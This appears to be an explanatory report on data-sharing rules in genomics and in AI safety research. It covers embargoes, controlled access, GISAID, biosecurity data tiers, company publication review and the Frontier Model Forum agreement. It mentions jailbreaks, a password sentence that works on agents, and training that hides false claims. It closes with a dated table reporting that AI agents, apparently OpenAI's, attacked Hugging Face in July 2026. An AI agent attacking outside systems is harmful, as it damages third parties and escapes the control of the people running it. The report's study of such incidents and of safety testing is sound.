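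Users can cite a marker paper, which describes the project, before the main results are ready. NHGRI made clear in 2003 that it did not regard a project description as equivalent to the first peer-reviewed analysis, so producers could publish one without giving up their main paper. But a marker paper doesn't stop an outsider from publishing a competing analysis first, so some projects added a publication embargo, a period in which users may study the data but may not publish specified analyses of it.

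### Different embargoes and one retraction

The Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE) is a large project to find the working parts of the human genome. According to *A User's Guide to the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE)*, from 2011, its data producers asked others not to publish genome-wide analyses of a dataset until the producers had published theirs or nine months had passed since they submitted the data, whichever came first. Anyone could publish immediately on one or a few places in the genome, and the project encouraged this.

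Other projects set stricter terms. Teams in a European project to sequence many species, described in *The European Reference Genome Atlas* (2024), shared new data with each other immediately, but each team could keep its data out of public archives until its first publication, for up to two years. Both this restriction and ENCODE's are called embargoes, but outsiders could use ENCODE's data while they waited to publish, whereas they might be unable to see the European data at all.

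The Study of Addiction: Genetics and Environment (SAGE) set an embargo with a fixed end date of September 23, 2009. Because its data came from medical research participants, only approved applicants could have it, and they signed an agreement not to submit findings for publication before that date. On August 31, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a paper online linking the gene *PKNOX2* to substance dependence in women of European origin. Chen, Cho and colleagues (2009) withdrew it nine days later in *Retraction for "PKNOX2 gene is significantly associated with substance dependence"* and apologized for breaching the embargo.

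They gave the embargo, not an error in the science, as the reason for the retraction. The finding reappeared in another journal in January 2011 as *The nuclear transcription factor PKNOX2 is a candidate gene for substance dependence* (2011). The first paper had come out 23 days before the embargo ended, but the finding had no valid published version until 16 months after it ended. The new paper used data from several studies, so the breach may not explain the whole delay.

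The table compares the main terms.

| Policy or project | What outsiders had to wait to do | How long |
|---|---|---|
| NHGRI traces, 2000 | Publish a complete assembly or other large-scale analysis | Until the producers' first paper, with no limit |
| SAGE | Submit any findings for publication | Until September 23, 2009 |
| Toronto recommendation, 2009 | Publish a global analysis | Ideally no more than one year |
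| ENCODE, 2011 | Publish a genome-wide analysis | Nine months, or until the producers published |
| European Reference Genome Atlas, 2024 | Get the data from public archives | Until first publication, for at most two years |

SAGE's embargo was the easiest to enforce because every user had signed for the data and knew when the embargo ended, and nobody had to decide whether an analysis was "global". The Fort Lauderdale participants had none of these advantages, because anyone could download data from GenBank anonymously. Even under SAGE's embargo, the journal put the *PKNOX2* paper online before anyone stopped it. Retraction could punish the breach, but the data producers' work would still no longer be new.

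### Did the system protect producers?

People at the Toronto workshop reported that outsiders' papers had rarely affected the producers' later publications. Their report is useful evidence because some of them had direct experience of early release. But funders who supported the practice organized the workshop, and a small laboratory that had lost its main paper to outsiders was less likely to attend.

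In *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, a 2014 study of scientists who had contributed to the NIH's database of genetic and health data, two contributors in the small sample said that other scientists had published on their data before the embargo ended. The study also found that fewer than 20 percent of users had contacted the people who collected the data, although users were encouraged to. It recommended a longer embargo and checks for violations by journals and the NIH before publication.

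Nanda and Kowalczuk (2014) judged in *Unpublished genomic data*, an editorial for a genomics journal, that the process usually worked well but that openness could leave data producers vulnerable. None of this evidence shows in what share of projects an outsider published the first major analysis, but it is consistent with a system that worked for most producers and let a few down badly.

How long producers need is also uncertain. *Troubleshooting Public Data Archiving*, an article on sharing data after publication, reports that 7.4 percent of authors using the Dryad repository before September 2013 chose a one-year embargo when they could have one without giving a reason. Most of the others apparently saw no need for it. But these authors had already published a paper on their data, so they had less to lose than a sequencing center that had published nothing. The article also cites a study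 of gene-expression data which found that two years covered most of the original authors' reuse, but it suggests that ecologists, who may collect data over many years, need longer.

Some scientists thought data producers had too much protection. *Toward unrestricted use of public genomic data* (2019), an article in *Science*, argued that publication interests should not limit access to public data. It said that restrictions remained common even on data officially approved for public release, and often conflicted with the funders' own terms. Aristides Patrinos, who had signed the HGP's warning letters to Germany and Japan, was a co-author. The article's complaint is fair when restrictions have no end date or users discover them only after doing the work, but it is less persuasive against a nine-month embargo on one kind of paper, which leaves users free to do almost everything else.

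### Technicians, engineers and junior researchers

The Fort Lauderdale participants treated each data producer as a single party. They wanted users to cite the project and centers to publish their own analyses, but they made no rule about who within a center should be an author. A sequencing technician, or an engineer who wrote the software that posted data every night, got a publication only if the center listed them on the marker paper or the main paper. An acknowledgment to a genome center helped these staff even less than one had helped Rowen, who was at least mentioned by name.

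The Toronto participants came closer to addressing the problem by suggesting that funders and universities reward scientists for releasing data early when deciding on grants and promotions, and that databases track how often others used and cited each dataset. But grant renewals mainly benefit grant holders. Citation counts could help a center's staff only if the center named them on the dataset and employers valued the counts.

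Early release let junior scientists outside the large centers work on data that their own laboratories could never have afforded to produce. It could also expose junior data producers to competition from bigger groups with more people and experience. *Open data and digital morphology*, a 2017 article about sharing scans of animals and fossils, says this competition is particularly hard for early-career researchers who work alone, and suggests embargoes as a possible solution. But a fixed-length embargo still favors a large group, which can do more analysis in nine months than one person can.

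More recent guidance still relies on users' courtesy. *Ten simple rules for using public biological data for your research*, from 2023, advises users to acknowledge the people who generated open data, even if those people have not asked for acknowledgement. The European Reference Genome Atlas goes further. Its data policy has attribution rules for all publications associated with its genomes. Neither the paper nor the policy is evidence that users comply, or that a data citation has helped a technician or software engineer get a job or promotion.

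## How genomics came to restrict some releases, 2002 to 2026

Centers that posted DNA sequences overnight for the Human Genome Project revealed little about any living person, because the donors were anonymous and no medical history went with the sequences. But a single reference sequence cannot show which genetic differences contribute to disease, so scientists compare the DNA of thousands of people whose illnesses they know. Publishing each person's DNA with a diagnosis could expose that person to an insurer or employer, and could also expose relatives, who share much of the same DNA and never agreed to take part.

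Genetic data can identify people even after their names are removed. In 2006, while the NIH was preparing its first rules for such studies, the epidemiologist Robert Elston called DNA typing "a complete identifier, better than a name and address", according to The Scientist's *NIH reins in genome access*. He opposed making databases of people's genotypes available at all.

Participants also agree to particular uses of their data, and a scientist who downloads it anonymously has not agreed to keep to those uses. Cook-Deegan (2017), in *Beyond Bermuda*, adds that national laws differ and that clinics, companies and consumers, as well as scientists, now use genomic data. By 2017 the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, which develops standards for sharing such data, had more than 800 members from 70 countries, too many to agree on a rule by a show of hands, as the Bermuda delegates had.

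### The HapMap license

The International HapMap Project, which began in 2002, catalogued genetic differences among 270 people from four populations. It collected no names or medical information, but it restricted its data at first because its leaders feared that a company would combine the data with a little of its own, patent the resulting patterns, and stop everyone else from using them.

Until December 2004, anyone who wanted the individual genotypes had to accept a license on the project's website. Users promised not to restrict other people's use of the data, through patents or otherwise, and to share it only with people who had accepted the same terms. The HGP had released its sequence without any such condition.

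Users could accept the license in a few minutes, but it banned them from sharing the data with anyone who had not accepted it, which kept the genotypes out of public databases. The project dropped the license once its map was detailed enough to make such patents unlikely.

### Finding one person in pooled data

A genome-wide association study compares how common hundreds of thousands of genetic variants are in people with and without a disease. Under its 2007 policy for these studies, the NIH released individual records only to approved scientists, but it let anyone see the totals for each group. Geneticists assumed nobody could find an individual in these totals.

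Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that this was wrong. Suppose half of all copies of some gene in the general population are version A. A woman with two copies of version A joins a study of 100 patients. On average, she raises the frequency of A in that group from 50 to 50.5 percent. For each variant, the method calculates

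D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

where Y is the frequency in the person (0, 0.5 or 1), P the frequency in a reference population, and M the frequency in the pool. Here D is 0.500 − 0.495, or 0.005. A positive value means that the pool is slightly closer to her than the general population is.

One such value is almost worthless, because chance differences between groups of 100 people are about seven times as large. But a genotyping chip measures about 500,000 variants, and averaging that many shrinks the chance variation about 700-fold if the variants are independent. The test divides the average of D by its standard error:

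T = mean(D) / (SD(D) / √s)

where s is the number of variants. Someone outside the pool should score about zero, and a member should score well above it.

Homer and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of DNA from people whose genotypes they knew. In every mixture of more than 40 people, they identified all the contributors they tested, with no false positives, even when each person had supplied well under 1 percent of the DNA. The method distinguished contributors from non-contributors just as well with 50,000 variants as with all 500,000. In two-person mixtures, the test also picked out the contributors' parents and children, so a relative's DNA could be enough to reveal that someone had contributed.

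The same arithmetic that detects a person's DNA in a forensic mixture also works on a published table of allele frequencies. Somebody who had a woman's genotype could test whether she belonged to a study's disease group, and so learn her diagnosis. The paper appeared on August 29, 2008. By September 4, the NIH had removed the pooled results of all its genome-wide association studies from its public websites, and it planned to require the same review for access to them as for individual records.

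To use the method, an attacker needs the person's genotype from another source, which few strangers would have had in 2008. The method also produces considerably more false positives than its inventors believed, because it is hard to set an accurate threshold for deciding who was in the study. But a later NIH-led team confirmed that the method could identify participants or their close relatives from pooled results, according to the Flinn Foundation's *NIH-Led Study Confirms Ability to Identify Individuals from GWAS Data*.

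In November 2018, the NIH made the pooled results of most studies public again and kept restrictions only on those from sensitive studies. Withdrawing the files within a week was reasonable, since nobody can recall a file that others have copied, but taking ten years to restore most of them is harder to justify.

### Asking for controlled data

Individual records stayed under controlled access, which means they are released only to approved applicants who accept conditions of use. A biologist might, for example, want the records of a diabetes study from dbGaP, the NIH's database of genotypes and medical traits. The institution that collected the data will already have certified that the data are appropriate to share and recorded which uses the participants agreed to.

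1. **Application.** The biologist submits a Data Access Request describing her project and naming the people at her institution who will use the data. Collaborators elsewhere have to apply separately.
2. **Institutional sign-off.** An official at her university signs the request, which makes the university responsible along with her.
3. **Committee decision.** A committee of NIH employees checks whether the project fits the participants' consent. People who agreed only to diabetes research have not agreed to a study of intelligence.
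4. **Terms of use.** She promises not to identify anyone or pass the data on, and to meet security standards that the NIH tightened in January 2025. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) adds that she may not put the data into a public AI tool or share a generative model trained on it.
5. **Renewal.** Approval lasts a year. She then reports her progress and asks for another year, or closes the project and destroys her copies.

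Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that the committee's decision can take months. They also report complaints that some decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at disfavored research, and that scientists can seldom appeal. A two-month wait is about 60 times as long as the wait for HGP sequence from a center that kept to the daily rule.

Filling in forms is a much smaller burden than waiting. According to PRIA's *NIH Refines Genomic Data Sharing Online Tools*, the NIH estimates that all respondents together spend 9,784 hours a year on its genomic data-sharing forms and systems, about the working time of five full-time staff. The system has also given many scientists data they could not have had otherwise. NIH staff reported in *Nature Genetics* in 2014 that dbGaP had given 2,221 investigators access to 304 studies, and that their work had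 led to 924 publications.

Breaches are harder to count, but GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, lists the kinds of violation that the NIH confirmed between July 2018 and May 2024. Some users did research outside their approved project or broke limits on for-profit work. In other cases unapproved people got access, somebody compromised a server, or a laboratory failed to remove identifying details.

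The NIH learned of these violations from progress reports, confessions and whistleblowers. It did not proactively audit whether users had, for instance, encrypted the data, so any total would be a minimum, and nobody knows how many violations it would miss. The NIH had the same difficulty with its six-month deadline of 1992.

### From 2007 to the 2025 draft

The NIH's 2007 policy gave data producers a publication embargo of up to a year. The Genomic Data Sharing Policy of 2014 ended that embargo but let the NIH delay release for up to six months. The Scientist's *NIH Issues Genomic Data Sharing Rules* reported that the 2014 policy also extended the two-tier system of open and controlled data to more types of genomic data. The Data Management and Sharing Policy of 2023 covers all kinds of scientific data and has a much looser deadline.

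In December 2025, the NIH (2025) proposed a new policy on controlled access and a revision of the 2014 rules.

| Policy | Data covered | Deadline | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Genome-wide association studies | Submission after quality checks | Committee approval for individual records; embargo of up to a year |
| 2014 | Large-scale genomic data | For human data, release within six months of submission, or when a journal accepted the first paper if sooner | Committee approval where consent required it; no embargo |
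| 2023 | All scientific data from NIH-funded research | Publication or the end of the grant, whichever comes first | A data-sharing plan, with controls where needed |
| 2025 draft | Human genomic data from 100 people or more | Available within six months of generation | Controlled access, with narrow exceptions |

The draft's six-month limit is the same as the 1992 limit. Scientists would use the time to clean and check the data, and would not have to share the machines' raw output at all.

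The draft would also make controlled access the default for genomic data and ten other types, including protein data and facial images. An institution could share these data openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk very low, or if a law or international agreement required or authorized open sharing. But the NIH suggested that pooled genomic results typically need no controls, consistent with its 2018 decision.

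The proposal was still under consideration in November 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a tracker of changes in research rules. Randolph (2026) reports in *FASEB Responds to Proposed NIH Controlled-Access Data Policy* that FASEB, a federation of biology societies, wanted a clearer account of what institutions would have to do.

### Closing data to six countries

Until 2025, a committee decided whether a scientist could access controlled data mainly on the basis of her project. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) made her location decisive as well, cutting off institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from NIH's controlled repositories from April 4 that year. The notice applied a 2024 executive order and the resulting Justice Department rule, which restrict bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to these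 countries.

The ban ended existing projects and blocked new applications, an NIH spokesperson told Fierce Biotech (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*). It closed 21 datasets, according to *China races to build massive biobanks* in The Straits Times. Scientists around the world had used one of them, a cancer dataset covering 46 percent of the US population, for at least 17,000 papers.

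US officials feared that a foreign government could use such data for blackmail or military advantage. A person's genome does not change, so a government could keep using it for decades. But the country ban cannot stop leaks from approved laboratories elsewhere, and GAO found that the NIH was not checking those laboratories comprehensively. Alder reported in FedScoop that an inspector general had found that the NIH did not tell one of its contractors to treat genomic data as high risk.

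In September, the NIH (2025) addressed part of this problem by setting common security and access standards for its repositories. The standards took full effect on February 25, 2026. The NIH also extended its security rules to the collections of blood, tissue and other human samples that it funds.

China has restricted its own data too. A 2020 law tightened controls on sending genetic data abroad, and in November 2026 the health ministry published revised rules on human genetic resources, according to Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity* (2026). Chinese laboratories are also building their own collections, including one with samples from 33,000 children. Scientists in each country may now spend years collecting data that the other already has.

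### Credit as a condition: GISAID

GISAID is a database of virus sequences that restricts use mainly to protect the people who supply the sequences. It opened in 2008 after a dispute over bird flu. Indonesia had stopped sending virus samples abroad because foreign companies could use them to develop vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. GenBank allowed anonymous downloads, so a laboratory that deposited a sequence there had little control over how others used it.

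GISAID's users must register under their real names and agree to credit both the laboratory that collected a sample and the one that sequenced it, to try to collaborate with them, and not to share the data with anyone who has not registered. The Fort Lauderdale participants had relied on voluntary courtesy for the same purposes. No committee reviews each project, so access is much faster than at dbGaP.

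During the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratories around the world deposited more than 15 million coronavirus sequences in GISAID. Public health agencies used them to follow new variants, often within weeks of a patient's test. The deposits are good evidence that many governments and laboratories found GISAID's terms acceptable, but they might have shared without those terms, because the pandemic gave everyone strong reasons to share. The first genome of the virus made public, in January 2020, appeared on an open discussion site with no such agreement.

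The ban on redistributing data meant scientists could not publish the full sequences behind an analysis for others to check. In 2021 hundreds of scientists signed an open letter asking laboratories to deposit coronavirus sequences in the fully open databases as well.

A more serious dispute concerned GISAID's role in enforcing the terms. In March 2023 an international group found genetic data that Chinese scientists had uploaded to GISAID. The data came from the Wuhan market linked to many of the first COVID-19 cases. The group found raccoon dog DNA in samples that had tested positive for the virus. After it contacted the Chinese scientists, the data were no longer visible in GISAID. When the group published a report, GISAID temporarily suspended the group members' accounts, saying they had broken the terms by publishing before the scientists who had produced the data. The members said they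 had tried to collaborate.

That spring, the journal *Science* reported that other scientists had lost access after disagreements with GISAID, and that outsiders struggled to find out who governed it. One private organization wrote the rules, judged the breaches and controlled the data, and a suspended user had no independent body to appeal to. GISAID's defenders could point out that a promise of credit means little unless somebody enforces it.

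### Restriction because of misuse

Some biological data is dangerous even when it doesn't identify anyone. In 2011 two laboratories altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread between ferrets through the air, and a US advisory board asked them to leave the details out of their papers. The government had no practical way to give the details only to scientists who needed them. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full by June.

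AI has broadened the question. A model trained on enough data about viruses might help somebody design a more dangerous one, even if no single record contains instructions. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on data that could be used this way. The Axios article *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) says they endorsed a specific framework, but the people who wrote it claim only that the group supported data controls.

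*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) presented that framework, which grades new data by hazard. Bloomfield and colleagues set out its five levels in their more technical paper.

| Level | Examples of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
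| 2 | Experiments on which animal species a virus can infect, or how it evades detection | Verified identity, hardware keys and watermarks |
| 3 | Experiments on how human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use, inside a secure computing system |
| 4 | Data on variants that spread better or cause worse disease than the natural virus | Advance screening of users, inside the most closely monitored systems |

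In a secure system, scientists bring their software to the data and take away only results that somebody has checked. Such a system could have helped with the bird flu papers in 2012.

The evidence that training data matters comes from models such as Evo 2, which learns patterns in DNA. Its developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data, and it performed poorly on human viruses. When some of the researchers who proposed the framework trained it further on human viruses, its predictions improved. This suggests that leaving data out gives little protection if anyone can download the same data and train the model on it. It also shows a limit of the proposed framework, which would not restrict data that is already public.

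Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the levels are preliminary. They assume that results from experiments on what a virus does are more dangerous than its sequence alone, but some models already predict a virus's fitness from its sequence. If such models become common, level 1 may be too lenient.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from a University of Virginia researcher, raises the opposite concern, that the framework might have restricted data from early experiments on how mutations helped the coronavirus enter cells and evade antibodies. The framework would lift restrictions on any virus causing a significant outbreak, which answers most of this objection. But the restrictions would apply until someone recognized the outbreak, and the most valuable data may come from the weeks before that. Vaccine developers also rely on earlier work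 on related viruses, and that work would still be restricted.

The proposed rules try to avoid the faults of dbGaP. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, get a decision by a guaranteed deadline, and be able to appeal to an independent body. A board separate from the NIH would write objective definitions, and the rules would cover private companies as well as grant holders. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar tiers for biological AI tools. Neither proposal is law. A US policy of July 2026 restricts high-risk research on pathogens, but it mainly concerns which experiments scientists may do.

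### What the restrictions cost and protected

| Restriction | Cost in speed | What it protected |
|---|---|---|
| HapMap license | Minutes to accept, but no copying into public databases until December 2004 | Everyone's freedom to use the data, against patents |
| Withdrawal of pooled results | A committee review to see them, for about ten years | Participants' diagnoses |
| dbGaP review | Up to months, with yearly renewal | Participants' privacy and the limits of their consent |
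| Country ban | No access at all from six countries | Americans' data, against foreign governments |
| GISAID agreement | Registration, and no free redistribution | Producers' credit and their willingness to share |
| Redaction of the bird flu papers | Several months | Very little, because both papers appeared in full |
| Hazard levels (proposed) | None for most data; an approval process at levels 3 and 4 | The public, against engineered pandemics |

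The delays are easier to observe than the benefits, because scientists know how long they waited for a committee, but nobody can count the participants whom strangers would have identified without the restrictions. The confirmed violations at the NIH show that approved users sometimes break the rules, which is a reason to vet users but also a sign that vetting is not enough.

The case for the privacy controls is the strongest, because a named person bears the harm and cannot undo it. The case for the country ban is weaker as long as security within the United States goes largely unchecked. Of the restrictions that took effect, the HapMap license came closest to ending when it was no longer needed. The NIH took a decade to reopen most pooled results, and its country ban has no end date.

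## How AI safety research is shared, 2023 to 2026

AI safety organizations mostly decide for themselves what to share, with whom and when. They make some of their work public, as was done with the human genome, and share some with only a few companies or governments. No two funders dominate the field as the NIH and the Wellcome Trust dominated human sequencing, and several of the largest safety teams work inside companies that compete to sell AI models.

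### Open tools and datasets

In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released its evaluation software, Inspect, under an open-source license. A test written in Inspect has a set of tasks, a program that runs a model on them, and a scorer that grades the results. Once one laboratory has written a test, others can run it on their own models. The institute's engineers develop Inspect in a public code repository, so outsiders can see most changes soon after they are made. This is one of the closest parallels in AI safety to the Sanger Centre's nightly posting, though no rule requires the institute to do it.

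Companies tend to release a tool after using something similar themselves. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. In Petri, one AI model acts as an auditor and talks with the model being tested in invented situations, and another model scores the transcripts for behavior such as deception. Anthropic tried it on 14 models, using 111 written scenarios. It had already used similar auditing agents on its Claude 4 models, which launched in May, so outsiders waited about five months for a version they could run.

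In March 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for following the steps inside a model that lead to an answer. An open-source library that applies the method to freely downloadable models followed in May.

Researchers also publish datasets, but sometimes hold part of them back. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) released *AgentHarm*, a collection of harmful requests for testing AI agents, and kept some of the tasks private.

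An open license sets out what users may do with a file once they have it, but it does not require the producers to release the next version or to release anything by a particular date.

### Papers and company review

Researchers at a company usually need its permission to publish. In spring 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made permission harder to get. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). A passage quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a process in which researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing.

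The newspaper's sources said the company had held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. This matters more for safety than the embargo does, because finding weaknesses in models is a large part of safety research. The evidence is limited because it comes from the recollections of a few insiders, who did not say how many safety papers were affected. DeepMind does publish some safety work. In July 2024, for example, it released Gemma Scope, a set of tools for studying the inside of its open models.

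Unlike ENCODE's embargo, DeepMind's keeps outsiders from seeing the work at all, and it delays credit for the company's own scientists.

Some company researchers share findings faster by skipping the formal paper. Anthropic's alignment team keeps a blog for research notes and early findings that it does not consider worth a full publication. This is a form of prepublication release, but the team chooses which findings to post.

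Companies have also promised to publish the results of safety tests on their own models. At a 2024 summit cohosted by Britain and South Korea, Google and other developers pledged to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to disclose whether outside organizations took part in the testing. Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Google published a simplified six-page card three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

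Google had called the March version a "preview", so people could argue about whether the model had been released. The genome centers' 2 kb threshold was harder to dispute in this way.

### Tests that companies and governments run together

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

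Both published their findings on August 27. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse than its own models did. OpenAI reported that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which limited their errors but made them less useful. Each company let a competitor publish unflattering results about its products. DeepMind's scientists said their employer had stopped papers of this kind.

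Anthropic had done its testing in June and early July, so the public waited at least seven weeks for the results. OpenAI launched GPT-5, which the exercise had not covered, on August 7, and many readers would have been more interested in that model by the time the results came out. The companies called the exercise a pilot and did not commit to a schedule for repeating it.

Government institutes exchange information under their own agreements. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to share information and run joint tests. They tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on October 22, 2024, and published a joint report of their findings on November 19, four weeks after the release.

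That November, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Union formed an international network. Its members have run joint exercises to compare their methods, including one, published in July 2025, on testing AI agents. The exercises give other laboratories better methods, but outsiders see only what the governments decide to publish.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

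The most formal exchange among developers takes place through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body launched in July 2023. In March 2025, all its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The agreement limits this sharing to members, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The participants are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

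What a firm shares must fall into one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities.** These are flaws that could undermine a model's safety, security or intended working. Examples are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and tampering with training data.
- **Threats.** These are attempts to get unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who is behind them.
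- **Capabilities of concern.** These are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Firms that receive the information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, including testing models, improving safeguards, conducting safety research and preparing for incidents.

The imaginary team's password sentence clearly belongs in the first category, and the other five firms would want to know whether it works on their own agents. The team's finding that training hides false claims without removing them might count as a weakness under a broad reading of the category. The labelled logs and the evaluation tool do not obviously fit any category. The agreement mainly covers urgent security information, so most of what a safety program produces from week to week falls outside it.

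The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols in the first year of the agreement. The forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security whose answers could be used for good or harm. Before the agreement, it had helped notify researchers at other firms about jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's threat reports.

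The forum writes that this information led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it does not say how many items were shared, describe a specific fix, or report how long a warning took to reach the other firms. By contrast, the HGP's centers had to report how many megabases they had promised alongside how many they had produced.

The Frontier Model Forum's full agreement is not public either. A commenter in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, complained that this made it impossible to examine how, or whether, the forum would enforce it. None of the forum's public descriptions includes a deadline for sharing.

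The forum defends its narrow scope by arguing that a vague mandate would give recipients too much information they can't use, and that firms will share less if they fear regulators, lawsuits or loss of competitive advantage. This is persuasive for jailbreaks, because a company that reports one reveals an embarrassing flaw in its own model to its rivals, but less so for a testing tool or a set of labelled logs, which another firm could use without embarrassing anyone.

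The same commenter suggested that company lawyers and press officers might let researchers share safety findings with other laboratories even when they would not approve publication. That could allow some of the work that internal review now blocks to be shared. Universities and nonprofit laboratories would still not see it unless the forum greatly widened its membership. The forum currently plans to start with other frontier AI companies, explore sharing with governments, and distribute some tools it considers too sensitive for public release.

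### What funders require

Grant terms are an obvious place for a release rule, and genomics put its rule there after Bermuda. The largest recent program to fund safety research at many organizations is the Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025 with £15 million. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the first backers. More companies joined later, as announced in the British government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

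The fund has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The institute thinks it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, but it expects to offer other academic grants.

The institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), funds projects under a standard contract, the *Grant Funding Agreement*. Grantees own what they produce, but they give the government a permanent, free, worldwide license to use the material to support other projects, including the right to publish it. Grantees may spend grant money on publishing their results but are not required to publish them. The contract is looser than the NHGRI's 1996 grant condition, which required rapid release.

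The contract's terms on credit mainly benefit the funder. Grantees must acknowledge the department in presentations and publicity, and publicity must carry its logo. The contract has no terms about naming the people who built a dataset or wrote the software, which was also a weakness of the Fort Lauderdale agreement.

DSIT could already enforce a release date. It pays grantees monthly, after they have done the work and reported on it, and it can suspend payments or reclaim money for a serious breach. The department could add a release date to the contract's blank milestone schedule without changing its standard terms.

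UK AISI judges proposals partly on how the researchers plan to share their findings, and a successful application becomes part of the contract. A laboratory that promised in its application to release a dataset within a month of finishing it might therefore be bound to do so.

Other backers of the Alignment Project may set different terms, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. In August 2025, applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish. UK AISI answered in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that this would depend on the funding source and the type of project, and advised them to check with the funder before sharing results. Companies that took venture capital through the program might face extra limits on commercial or sensitive information. Two laboratories in the program could therefore have different publication rules, and might not know them when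 they applied.

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, has written clearer terms for part of its £59 million Safeguarded AI program. The program aims to provide mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely in a particular use, such as running part of a power grid. In February 2025, ARIA invited teams to build the program's core software and user interfaces, and planned to split £14.2 million among three to six of them.

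The call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), required these teams to publish what they made. Software had to be released under two open-source licenses, MIT and Apache 2, so that users could choose either. Everything else had to carry a Creative Commons license that lets people reuse it if they credit its creators. A team that patented something had to pledge not to use the patent aggressively. ARIA wanted ideas to move freely among the teams. It also hoped that several countries or companies would one day use the software to check one another's claims about AI systems, and thought they would trust it only if they could inspect it.

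ARIA took a different approach in June 2025, when it sought a single organization to do the program's machine-learning research for £18 million. In this second call, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA planned to have the research done in a secure environment, with measures to stop trained models and algorithmic ideas from leaking. It set no intellectual property requirements and asked applicants to propose their own, including how they would decide when to release an invention openly. The two kinds of work carry different release risks, so it was sensible not to apply one rule to both.

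| Term | DSIT grants, Alignment Project | ARIA software and interface grants | ARIA machine-learning call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Not required; restrictions decided case by case | Required | Applicant proposes |
| License | Government may use and publish the material to support other projects | Creative Commons for most work; MIT and Apache 2 for software | Applicant proposes |
| Credit | Funder's name and logo | Users must credit the creators of Creative Commons material | No set terms |
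| Regular reports to the funder | Monthly | Quarterly | Quarterly |
| Time limit for public release | None | None in the licensing terms | None |

ARIA also has a newer program on AI agents that work together, which includes a track for open-source tools. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* gives priority to software that coordinates agents.

### Disclosure after the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, shows how quickly organizations disclose information when something has gone badly wrong. The dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and coverage in Fortune.

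| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| July 11–13 | AI agents attack Hugging Face | 0 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 3 |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 7 |
| August 26 | OpenAI and two outside investigators publish reports | 44 |

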